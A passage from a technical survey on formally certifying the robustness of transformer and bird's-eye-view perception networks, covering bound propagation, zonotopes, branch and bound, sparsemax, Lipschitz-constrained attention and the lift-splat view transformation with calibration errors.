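Backward bounds take a lot of computation in a transformer because attention connects every token to every other. With $m$ sub-layers and $n$ tokens, a fully backward method needs on the order of $m^2n^2$ coefficient matrices. The $m^2$ arises because each sub-layer's bounds have to pass back through all earlier ones. A matrix relating two tokens of width $d$ has $d^2$ entries, so doubling the width quadruples its size.

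The 2020 verifier reduces this cost by never passing backward through attention:

1. Before the first attention layer, it computes backward bounds on the queries, keys and values as linear functions of the perturbed word vectors.
2. Inside attention, it works forward through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum. It stores the resulting linear functions for the attention output.
3. For each later sub-layer, it works backward only to the nearest attention output. There it inserts the stored functions, which lead straight to the word vectors.
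4. At the next attention layer, it starts from these new bounds and works forward again.

Errors can still cancel between attention layers, but not across one. In return, the number of matrices falls to the order of $m^2n$.

Shi and colleagues tested the shortcut by comparing three versions on text classifiers with a quarter of their usual width. The radii are Euclidean distances for one perturbed word, averaged over its possible positions in the sentence.

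| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | Stanford radius | Stanford time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined method lost almost nothing in precision and was five to seven times as fast as the fully backward one.

The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads, 256 coordinates per token and 512 neurons in the perceptron's hidden layer. All omitted the division in layer normalization. For each network, Shi and colleagues used ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words, or 16 when they perturbed two words. The last column is again the verified one-word radius divided by the distance to the nearest label-changing word.

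| Dataset and layers | Intervals, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Linear bounds, two words | Share of word distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 0.290 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 0.078 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 7% |
| Stanford, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.229 | 69% |
| Stanford, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.149 | 50% |
| Stanford, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 29% |

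Each additional layer shrank the radius certified with interval bounds by a factor of 300 to 1,400, but the radius certified with linear bounds by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.2. The distance to the nearest word that changes the label stayed almost the same as depth increased, which suggests that most of the decline came from looser bounds, though that distance is only an upper limit on the true robust radius. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too difficult to verify tightly.

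Computing time also rises steeply with depth. When Liu and colleagues later ran this verifier on wider networks, it took an average of 0.06 seconds on the Stanford data with one layer, 1.05 seconds with three and 11.4 seconds with six. From one layer to six, the time grew about 190-fold on the Stanford data and about 100-fold on Yelp, although the number of matrices should grow only about 36-fold.

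### When every token changes

The shortcut assumes that only a few words change, so the forward functions need coefficients for those words alone. It doesn't help with camera images because a change to the pixels affects every token.

For a 32-word sentence in which one vector of 256 numbers can vary, one attention head computes 1,024 scores, and each score has a lower and an upper function with 256 coefficients. These functions take about 2 megabytes in 32-bit precision. A camera image in Alpamayo-R1 has 376,320 colour values, and a head over its 160 tokens computes 25,600 scores. Storing both functions for every score would take about 77 gigabytes for one head in one layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest graphics processor available to entrants in the annual competition has 24 gigabytes of memory.

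A verifier can process the scores in batches, which reduces memory use but not the number of coefficients it has to compute. Six cameras with attention across all their tokens would produce 36 times as many scores and six times as many pixel values, and therefore 216 times as many coefficients.

### DeepT and its zonotopes

The verifier DeepT, which *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* introduced in 2021, carries zonotopes forward through the network. Its *multi-norm zonotope* has two groups of noise terms:

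$$c + \sum_j a_j \varphi_j + \sum_k b_k e_k .$$

Each $e_k$ varies separately in $[-1, 1]$, as in an ordinary zonotope. The $\varphi_j$ share one limit, such as their squares adding up to at most 1. DeepT can therefore represent a Euclidean ball around a word vector exactly. With 256 coordinates, the corners of the smallest box around that ball would be 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The shared limit does not help when each pixel varies in its own interval, because ordinary noise terms already describe that set exactly.

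To multiply two zonotopes, let $A$ and $B$ be their varying parts:

$$(c_1 + A)(c_2 + B) = c_1c_2 + c_1B + c_2A + AB .$$

The first three terms fit into a zonotope without error, so only $AB$ needs a bound. DeepT's fast method multiplies bounds on the sizes of $A$ and $B$. Its precise method examines the products of individual noise terms and uses the fact that a square such as $e_1^2$ is never negative. If $A$ and $B$ both equal $e_1$, the fast method gives $[-1, 1]$ and the precise method gives the true range, $[0, 1]$. But the precise method's computation grows with the square of the number of noise terms. A 32 × 32 colour image starts with 3,072 terms, which form more than 9 million ordered pairs.

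Nonlinear operations also add terms in every layer. With 160 tokens, the scores of a single head would add 25,600 terms. Verifiers therefore discard some terms, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as a common way to keep zonotopes fast. DeepT keeps the terms with the largest coefficients and replaces the rest with one independent term per value. This preserves only the strongest dependencies between values and treats the remainder as intervals would. For example, suppose $u$ and $v$ both equal $e_1 + 0.1\,e_2$, so that $u - v = 0$. If the verifier replaces $e_2$ with separate terms for $u$ and $v$, the difference can range over $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

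DeepT's average certified radii were 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. Such a ratio can be large simply because the older radius is close to zero, as it often is in deep networks, so it does not show that the new radius is large enough to be useful.

DeepT also proved robustness on long sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. A sentence with three options for each of 20 words has about 3.5 billion versions. DeepT still succeeded on a high share of sentences for which checking every version would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as running DeepT. Memory use was already substantial. The research group's code release, eth-sri's *DeepT*, requires 11 gigabytes of graphics memory for the experiments that use only the fast method and the 2020 verifier, and 24 gigabytes for the full set.

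### What has replaced these results

The 2020 and 2021 results are now dated. They concern text classifiers, and many of them perturb only one or two words. A ball around a word vector may also contain few or no other real words, a weakness that Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests too. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) adds that such balls cover substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps. The shortage of real inputs does not arise with small pixel changes, since every point in the box around an image is also a possible image, up to rounding.

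For single-word perturbations, BuFFeT has superseded the 2020 verifier. Liu and colleagues did not compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so it is unclear which gives tighter bounds on deep networks. For general use, the 2020 verifier's current successor is α,β-CROWN, which supports transformers. Since 2024 it has also been able to tune a blend of the two planes around each product, the same blend that BuFFeT uses.

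Newer set representations have not solved the problem of depth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues carried constrained polynomial zonotopes through a synthetic four-layer transformer that processes only 32 numbers. With a perturbation radius of 0.005, they certified 12.5% of attention queries in the third layer and none in the fourth. At 0.01, they certified none in either layer.

Their remedy approximates all the preceding layers together with one linear function at the original input. The number of noise terms no longer grows with depth, and certification succeeded in every setting where the layer-by-layer method had failed. However, they estimate the approximation error from 30 sampled points, so these certificates are not proofs. A sound version would need a guaranteed bound on the error of the whole stack, which brings back the original difficulty.

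### Branch and bound beyond ReLU

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for α,β-CROWN that can split the input range of any nonlinear operation. In a transformer, such operations include ReLUs, products, divisions, exponentials, squares and square roots. If a value feeds several operations, one split narrows the range for all of them.

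GenBaB begins with ordinary bound propagation and starts splitting only if that fails. It then repeats the following steps until it has proved every case or runs out of time:

1. It takes an unproved case and estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound on the margin. To save time, it uses stored linear bounds that lead directly from the candidate value to the network's input.
2. It splits the most promising range $[l, u]$ into $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$.
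3. It computes a new bound for each half, discards the halves with a positive bound and keeps the others for further splitting.

For ReLU, the obvious split point $p$ is 0. For other functions, GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, which is often not the midpoint. For example, suppose the exponential is split on $[-2, 2]$, and each piece is bounded above by the line through its end points and below by the tangent at its midpoint. Splitting at 0.6 then leaves about a quarter less area than splitting at 0. GenBaB computes these points in advance for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the same table works for every image.

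Which value is split and where it is split both affect how many problems can be verified. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested a small feedforward network with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, on 100 problems that plain CROWN could not verify. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 44. Splitting values at their midpoints, with a simple rule for choosing which values to split, raised this to 64. Switching to GenBaB's rule raised it to 74, and replacing the midpoints with GenBaB's precomputed split points raised it to 82.

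Splitting is less effective inside attention, where it removes only part of the error. The table gives the largest gap between each function and its upper line or plane, before and after one split at the midpoint.

| Operation | Input range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $[-1, 1]$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square | $[-1, 1]$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Product, splitting one factor | half-widths of 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

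An attention score adds up many such products. With 64 coordinates, splitting one query coordinate reduces the worst-case score error only from 0.32 to 0.3175. Halving the error would require splitting all 64 coordinates, which could produce $2^{64}$ cases. One split improves every score that uses the same query, but each by just as little.

To save time, GenBaB also keeps the old ranges for all values except the one it splits. Splitting a value in an early attention layer therefore does not narrow the ranges that determine the lines and planes in later layers, so much of the error accumulated across layers remains. In the vision transformers that Shi, Jin and colleagues tested, splitting only the ReLUs helped nearly as much as splitting all the nonlinear operations.

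## Attention variants designed to be easier to verify

A developer can make verification easier by changing the network instead of improving the verifier. Shi and colleagues, for example, left the division out of layer normalization. In attention, one option is to replace softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that makes exact verification possible for very small networks. Another is to redesign the layer to limit how quickly its output can change as its input changes.

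### Sparsemax

Sparsemax maps the scores $u_1, \dots, u_K$ to the nearest list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weights are

$$p_i = \max(0,\; u_i - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the one number that makes them sum to 1. To find it, sort the scores from largest to smallest, $\hat u_1 \ge \dots \ge \hat u_K$, and take the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\hat u_k > \hat u_1 + \dots + \hat u_k$. Then $\tau = (\hat u_1 + \dots + \hat u_k - 1)/k$. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the condition holds up to $k = 2$, so $\tau = (1.6 - 1)/2 = 0.3$ and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

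As long as the same tokens have positive weight, $\tau$ and the weights are linear functions of the scores. The formula changes only when a token gains or loses positive weight. With two tokens whose scores are $t$ and 0, the first token's weight is 0 up to $t = -1$, then $(1+t)/2$, and 1 from $t = 1$ onward. A verifier can handle each piece separately and exactly, as it does with ReLU. However, the middle piece has slope ½, twice the maximum slope of softmax.

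In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) computed the smallest input change that makes a transformer misclassify. They described the network by constraints, including sparsemax constraints for each query, and minimised the change with a commercial solver.

1. A $K \times K$ matrix of variables that can only be 0 or 1, with a single 1 in every row and column, puts the scores in order.
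2. For each $k$, another such variable records whether $1 + k\hat u_k - (\hat u_1 + \dots + \hat u_k)$ is positive. These variables add up to the number of tokens with positive weight.
3. A quadratic constraint replaces the division and fixes $\tau$.

Multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by values adds more quadratic constraints, so the encoding is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. It is exact except that it excludes inputs for which the quantity in step 2 lies between 0 and $10^{-6}$.

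### Exact results on a lane-departure model

Liao and colleagues tested the method on lane-departure warning. The input consists of 14 features, such as speed and distance from the lane centre, at each of ten moments within one second, and includes no images. The network predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and when. The transformers had two heads with four coordinates each, and the networks had about 1,600 neurons.

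Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy. With one layer and no division in the normalization, the sparsemax model predicted the direction correctly in 98.31% of cases, compared with 97.95% for softmax and 97.46% for a feedforward network of similar size.

Verification was slow even though only the features from the last time step could change. The optimization problem had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Solving it took an average of 2,367 seconds over five samples, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. Tighter interval bounds on sparsemax and a search that starts near the original input and moves outward cut the average to 223 seconds.

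The transformer tolerated a larger change than the feedforward network on 26 of 60 inputs, a smaller change on 32, and the same change on two. Liao and colleagues then trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs, allowing changes that added up to at most 0.01. The feedforward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. An incomplete verifier could not have established this difference, because its bounds might have been looser for the transformers.

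Sorting accounts for most of the program's size. Ordering ten scores takes 100 binary variables and step 2 takes ten more, so two heads with ten queries each need 2,200. One head over 160 tokens would need about 4.1 million. A smaller encoding should be possible, because $\tau$ is the only number for which the weights sum to 1. A solver could treat each $\max(0, u_i - \tau)$ as a ReLU with one binary variable, which would reduce the total for the 160-token head to 25,600.

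Sparsemax would leave the products in place. In Ataei's two-token proof of NP-hardness, it would change the first weight to $\tfrac12(1 + u^\top Q u'/T)$. This weight still rises with $u^\top Q u'$, so finding its maximum would still solve the maximum-cut problem.

### From a margin to a certified radius

The other approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

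$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm. Suppose class $c$ leads every rival by at least a margin $m$. The lead over rival $j$ is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves the scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|$. The label therefore cannot change while

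$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a network with Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ whose margin of 0.34 on a CIFAR-10 photograph gives a radius of 0.24. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the same image, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to erase it, so the ResNet's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103.

Once developers know a bound on $L$, each certificate takes one run of the network. They usually get the bound by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. The constant is the largest singular value for a weight matrix and 1 for ReLU. The product is often far too high for an ordinary network, so developers constrain every layer during training and use a loss that rewards large margins.

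These radii are Euclidean, so they are not directly comparable with an $\varepsilon$ that applies to every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing them all by one 8-bit step moves the image by $\sqrt{3072}/255 = 0.217$, or about 55/255. The usual test radius of 36/255 therefore allows all the values to change together by at most 0.65 of a step.

### Why ordinary attention has no finite constant

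Take three tokens that are single numbers, $t$, $R$ and $-R$, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. At $t = 0$, all of the first token's scores are 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. If $t$ rises slightly, weight moves from $-R$ to $R$. The output's slope at $t = 0$ is

$$\frac{2R^2 + 1}{3},$$

which is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. No finite $L$ covers every $R$. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this for dot-product attention in general, apart from trivial cases with zero weights.

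Pixel values are bounded, and the slope of attention has a maximum on any bounded set. But Kim and colleagues point out that this maximum may be too large to be useful. Each attention layer also has a different bounded set of inputs, which depends on the weights before it. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the maximum slope scales as the square root of the number of tokens when the token vectors have bounded length. With that scaling, attention across six cameras instead of one would multiply the bound by about 2.4 per layer, and by 216 over six layers.

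### Attention with a limited slope

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, $-\|q_i - k_j\|^2/\sqrt d$, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, the weights of $R$ and $-R$ shrink like $e^{-R^2}$, and the slope at $t = 0$ is at most about 1.65 for every $R$. The general proof requires queries and keys to use the same matrix, and the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. On a character-level language task, switching to distances barely reduced performance, and sharing the matrix reduced it a little. Dividing each layer by its bound, which limits the constant to 1, reduced performance noticeably more, although adding layers recovered much of the loss.

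Residual connections can also make the Lipschitz bound very large. If an update has Lipschitz constant 1, adding it to the token can double a change in the input, so the 24 additions in twelve blocks give a bound of about 17 million. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replace the sum with a weighted average of the token and its update. They also divide the attention scores by $d$ rather than $\sqrt d$, remove layer normalization and cap the singular values of the weight matrices.

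Newhouse and colleagues' language model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time with a Lipschitz bound of 10, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which makes any certified radius effectively zero. A certificate can only use this proven bound, even though the true constant may be much smaller. The largest activation they observed in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case.

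*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) describes a more recent design, in which an attention layer moves each token one step down the gradient of a convex function defined by the other tokens. If the step is short enough, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the token being updated. But changing an image also changes the other tokens, and the paper proves only that the constant with respect to those is finite. The safe step length also depends on the range of tokens reaching each layer, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. The paper is theoretical and reports no accuracy results.

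### Certified accuracy on images

The best Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers have dropped attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) starts from a vision transformer that exchanges information between positions by shifting some feature channels horizontally or vertically. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines such shifts with orthogonal matrices. Both operations preserve Euclidean distance exactly, so the Lipschitz bound stays at 1 and doesn't loosen from layer to layer, as such bounds usually do. The shifts are also the same for every image, so they don't require multiplying computed values together.

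The table gives clean accuracy and the share of test images that each model both classifies correctly and certifies at a radius of 36/255. CertViT, a 2023 design by Gupta and Verma, uses distance-based attention, and BRONet is a convolutional network. All figures are for models trained without synthetic images.

| Model | How positions interact | CIFAR-10, clean / certified | CIFAR-100, clean / certified | Tiny ImageNet, clean / certified |
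|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Distance-based attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| BRONet | Convolution | 81.6% / 70.6% | 54.3% / 40.2% | 41.2% / 29.0% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 85.0% / 73.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% | 45.5% / 35.0% |

CertViT, the only model here with attention, loses most of its accuracy when only predictions proven robust are counted. Attention may not be the only reason, since CertViT starts from pretrained weights and constrains them afterwards. Still, Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

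With synthetic training images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 68.6% of images at a radius of 72/255. That radius covers every change of at most one brightness step per value. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Changing every value in one Alpamayo-R1 camera image by one step moves the image a distance of 2.41, which is larger than both ImageNet radii.

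Some of these certificates depend on how the developers compute $L$. A common algorithm approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large, as Brau and colleagues warn. Menon and colleagues use this algorithm for LipShiFT and also multiply the bound by one minus the dropout rate, the share of values the network randomly sets to zero during training. This multiplication is valid only if the network scales its values down by the same factor when in use, which common implementations of dropout do not do.

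### What the redesigns cost

Developers can also keep the attention layer unchanged and train the network so that simple bounds work well on it. Interval-bound training computes the worst-case loss by interval arithmetic and minimises it along with the ordinary loss, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. There is little evidence about how well this works with attention, though one vision transformer in the annual verification competition was trained with an interval loss.

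All these methods require training, as does removing the division from layer normalization. Sparsemax seems to reduce accuracy the least, but that evidence comes from networks too small to process an image. Lipschitz designs have scaled to ImageNet only without attention, and their clean accuracy there is 57%, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%.

No published camera-to-map network appears to use any of these designs. The closest result is probably *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies the robustness of a convolutional network that assigns a class to every pixel. It excludes attention because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. Using distance-based attention to connect a map to camera images would also require a new proof, because the existing one assumes that queries and keys come from the same tokens through the same matrix,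 which is not the case for BEV queries and image features.

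## View transformation by predicted depth

BEVDet and BEVDepth build their maps without attention, but their view transformation contains a softmax followed by a multiplication of two computed values. A single image doesn't show how far away things are, so these networks predict a distribution over possible depths for each part of the image and use it to spread the image's features across the map. Both networks build on a method that *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) introduced for driving.

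### From image features to map cells

The method has four steps.

1. An image backbone turns each camera image into a coarse grid. For each image cell $p$, the network predicts a feature vector $c_p$ with $C$ channels and one score per depth bin. Softmax turns the scores into depth weights $\alpha_{p,d}$ that sum to 1.
2. The "lift" step places a scaled copy of the feature, $\alpha_{p,d}\,c_p$, at every depth $d$ along the ray through the image cell.
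3. Camera geometry gives each copy a position around the car. For an image cell at pixel coordinates $(u, v)$, it is $R\,K^{-1}(ud, vd, d)^\top + t$, where $K$ describes the lens and $R$ and $t$ describe the camera's orientation and position.
4. The "splat" step assigns each point to the nearest map cell, ignoring height, and adds up what each cell receives:

$$F_m = \sum_{(p,d)\ \text{in cell}\ m} \alpha_{p,d}\, c_p .$$

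A convolutional network then processes the map. The table gives typical sizes. The BEVDet rows come from *BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), and the last row comes from a reimplementation of BEVDepth in *MatrixVT* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2022).

| Network | Image, height × width | Depth bins | Channels | Map cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Splat, Shoot | 128 × 352 | about 41, 1 m apart | not given | 200 × 200, 0.5 m wide |
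| BEVDet-Tiny | 256 × 704 | about 59, 1 m apart | 64 | 128 × 128, 0.8 m wide |
| BEVDet-Base | 640 × 1600 | about 118, 0.5 m apart | 64 | 256 × 256, 0.4 m wide |
| BEVDepth | 256 × 704 | 112, 0.5 m apart | 80 | 128 × 128 |

With the BEVDepth settings, each camera has 16 × 44 image cells. Six cameras produce 473,088 points and nearly 38 million products of a depth weight and a feature value. If every point landed on the map, a map cell would receive 29 points on average.

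*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) adds two components that matter to a verifier. The depth network uses the camera's calibration parameters to rescale the image features, and a few convolutions between the lift and the splat mix neighbouring depth bins and image columns. A third change, comparing predicted depths with lidar measurements, affects only training.

### Known calibration

If the calibration is fixed, each point goes to the same map cell whatever the images contain. Zhou and colleagues write the splat as a matrix of zeros and ones that multiplies the list of points. A verifier can treat this matrix like any other weight matrix, so linear relaxations and zonotopes pass through it without loss. BEVDet also adds up at most about 300 points per cell and drops the rest. With fixed calibration it drops the same points every time, so the step stays linear.

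The matrix has about 7.8 billion entries for the BEVDepth settings, but each point contributes at most a single 1, so a verifier needs to store only the positions of the ones. Zhou and colleagues propose a faster version that first compresses each image column into one feature and one depth distribution, which leaves a sixteenth of the points. This version is less convenient for proofs because the compression uses max-pooling and multiplies the depth distributions by predicted weights, and both operations are nonlinear.

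Rounding error can matter here too, and a proof in exact arithmetic would miss it. To add up the points in each map cell quickly, Philion and Fidler sort the points by cell and keep a running total. They then find each cell's sum by subtracting the total just before its first point from the total at its last. Once the running total reaches 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a cell's sum can be wrong by about that much.

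### One pixel and two depth bins

The hard part to verify is the product of the depth weights and the feature. For example, an image cell might have a single feature value $c$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and two depth bins that fall into different map cells. If each depth weight lies in $[0.2, 0.8]$ and the two sum to 1, each map cell receives between $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$.

These ranges are exact for each map cell alone. If a later layer adds the two cells, interval arithmetic gives a total between 0.36 and 1.76. The true total is $\alpha_1 c + \alpha_2 c = c$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The computed range is seven times as wide as the true range because interval arithmetic allows both depth weights to be 0.2 at once, or both 0.8.

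Linear relaxation can avoid this loss. With the product planes that Shi and colleagues use in attention, the lower bounds for the two cells are

$$0.9\,\alpha_1 + 0.2\,c - 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\,\alpha_2 + 0.2\,c - 0.18 .$$

Their sum is $0.9(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2) + 0.4c - 0.36$. Since the weights sum to 1, this equals $0.54 + 0.4c$, which is at least 0.9.

| Method | Bounds on the total |
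|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.36 to 1.76 |
| These planes, with weights bounded separately | 0.36 to 1.76 |
| These planes, with weights summing to 1 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| The opposite pair of planes, with weights summing to 1 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| True range | 0.90 to 1.10 |

The same cancellation works for any number of bins, provided that the verifier keeps the sum constraint through the softmax.

This problem is easier than full attention. The scores come directly from the depth network, not from queries and keys, so the NP-hardness proof for attention heads does not apply. All bins of an image cell also share the same feature, while each token in attention has its own value.

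### Adding up pixels and cameras

With more depth bins, interval arithmetic can violate the sum constraint by a wider margin. Suppose 112 bins have equal scores, each score can move by 0.5 in either direction, and the feature is fixed at 1. Bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.37 to 2.68 for the weighted sum, although it is always 1. If the scores can move by 1, the range is 0.14 to 7.0.

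The errors then add up across image cells. For a level camera, all the image cells in one column project onto the same line on the ground, so 16 of them send their features to the same map position at each depth. If all 16 behave like the two-bin example, their true total lies between 14.4 and 17.6, but intervals give 5.8 to 28.2. If the next layer has small weights to compensate for the large sums, they shrink the true range and the error by the same factor.

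Where two camera views overlap, a map cell receives points from both. Pixel changes in different cameras are independent, so adding the two cameras' ranges loses no further information. But within one image, neighbouring features depend on many of the same pixels, and intervals don't capture this dependence either.

Convolutions on the map combine cells along a ray. The first convolution in Lift, Splat, Shoot reads a window of 7 × 7 cells (3.5 × 3.5 metres), which can contain several depth bins of the same image cell. How much precision intervals lose depends on the signs of the convolution's weights. If it subtracts one cell of the two-bin example from the other, intervals give −0.70 to 0.70, close to the true range of −0.66 to 0.66. The loss is much larger if it adds them. Suppose a neuron adds the two cells, subtracts 0.5 and applies ReLU. The true input to the ReLU lies between 0.4 and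 0.6, so the ReLU changes nothing. Intervals give −0.14 to 1.26 for this input, so the verifier has to relax the ReLU, which adds another error.

A backward method can avoid much of this by treating all the map cells together. For one later value, the backward pass produces a coefficient vector $\lambda_m$ for every map cell. The contribution of image cell $p$ is then

$$\sum_d \alpha_{p,d}\,\big(\lambda_{m(p,d)} \cdot c_p\big),$$

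where $m(p,d)$ is the map cell that receives the point. If the feature is fixed, this is a softmax-weighted sum with known coefficients. The sorting algorithm of Rezazadeh and Davoodi gives its exact minimum over any box of depth scores. If the feature varies, a verifier can replace each coefficient by its lower bound, and the result stays sound because the depth weights are never negative. Nobody appears to have tried this on a BEV network.

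Working backward also saves memory. The BEVDepth map has 1.3 million values, and the six images have 3.2 million colour values. Storing a lower and an upper linear function of the pixels for every map value would take about 34 terabytes in 32-bit precision. A backward pass for one value needs only one coefficient per colour value, or about 13 megabytes, but the verifier has to repeat the pass for each of the many later ReLUs whose range it needs.

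BEVDepth applies extra convolutions to the points before the splat, so one image cell's contributions to the map no longer sum to $c_p$, which makes the cancellation harder to preserve. A linear relaxation can still express the values in terms of the depth weights, but only after relaxing any activation functions between these convolutions.

### Removing the product

A developer can remove the product by not predicting depth. *Fast-BEV* (2023) builds on a design that assumes every depth along a ray is equally likely. The depth weights are then constants, and with fixed calibration the whole view transformation is linear.

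Giving every depth the same feature lowers accuracy somewhat. Philion and Fidler compared their network, which predicts depth, with an earlier design that uses uniform depth. They scored both on the nuScenes driving dataset by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true car regions by the total area the two cover together. Predicted depth scored 32.1% and uniform depth 29.7%.

Li and colleagues replaced the predicted depth weights with random ones that stayed frozen during training and testing. Mean average precision fell only from 28.2 to 24.5 out of 100. They suggest that the detector can work as long as some of the feature reaches the correct depth. Frozen weights make the step linear, so a verifiable version of this basic detector might lose less than four points. The loss is larger when compared with a detector that has good depth estimates. Lidar supervision and the two added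 components raised the score to 32.2, and giving the basic detector true depths from lidar raised its score to 47.0.

### Uncertain calibration

A proof for fixed calibration covers only one set of camera parameters. Philion and Fidler note that calibration changes between recordings even within the nuScenes dataset. Some fast implementations store the correspondence between pixels and map cells in a table, and Yokokawa and Kasahara (2026) point out in *FlashBEV* that this table must be rebuilt whenever the parameters change. A proof would also have to be redone unless it covers a range of parameters from the start.

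An error of 0.1° in a camera's calibrated horizontal angle shifts a point at a distance of 40 metres by 7 centimetres, and an error of 1° shifts it by 70 centimetres. As the error grows, the point stays in the same map cell until it crosses a boundary, and then its entire feature jumps to the next cell. The map is therefore a discontinuous function of the angle and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Between jumps the gradient through the splat is zero, so it gives a gradient-based attack no useful signal.

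In the two-bin example, suppose the second point lies close enough to the boundary between map cells B and C that it could fall in either. Either B receives between 0.18 and 0.88 and C receives nothing, or the reverse. A verifier can check the two cases separately or merge them. Merging gives each cell an interval from 0 to 0.88, which allows the feature to disappear or be counted twice. A tighter relaxation gives B a share $z$ of the feature and C a share $1 - z$, with $z$ between 0 and 1. This preserves the total but adds another product of uncertain quantities.

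All the points from one camera move together, which limits the number of ways they can be assigned to map cells. For example, suppose BEVDet-Tiny has a level front camera with a 70° field of view, and its horizontal angle may be wrong by up to 0.1° in either direction. Points from the same image column and depth share a map position, so there are roughly 2,200 separate positions. About 350 of them would cross a cell boundary as the angle varies, which gives about 350 different assignments. If the images are fixed, the depth weights and features are constants, so running the network once per assignment covers every angle in the range. At the 15.6 runs per second that Huang and colleagues report, this would take less than half a minute.

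If the pixels vary too, each assignment needs its own proof. With three angles and three directions of movement, the number of assignments can grow roughly as the sixth power of the number of crossings, and each of six cameras may have its own error. Errors in the car's estimated motion cause a similar problem for networks that combine frames from different times. BEVDepth moves points from earlier frames into the car's current coordinates, so such an error shifts all the points of an earlier frame. BEVDepth's depth network also takes the calibration as an input, so calibration errors change the depth weights and features. Checking each assignment once is therefore not enough for this network, even with fixed images.

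A smoother splat would remove the jumps. Zhou and colleagues note that their matrix can also represent other rules, such as Gaussian sampling, which can spread each point over several cells. Each cell's share of a point would then change gradually with the calibration, so a verifier could bound it like any other smooth function.

Philion and Fidler tested how calibration errors affect their network. Training with large random errors made it more robust to large errors at test time, while training without errors worked best when the test errors were small.

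### Published bounds for a moving camera

Nobody appears to have published a deterministic proof for a lift-splat network, with or without calibration errors. The closest results are for image classifiers whose camera moves. In a BEV network, such a movement would change the pixels but not the stored calibration, so the splat would stay the same.

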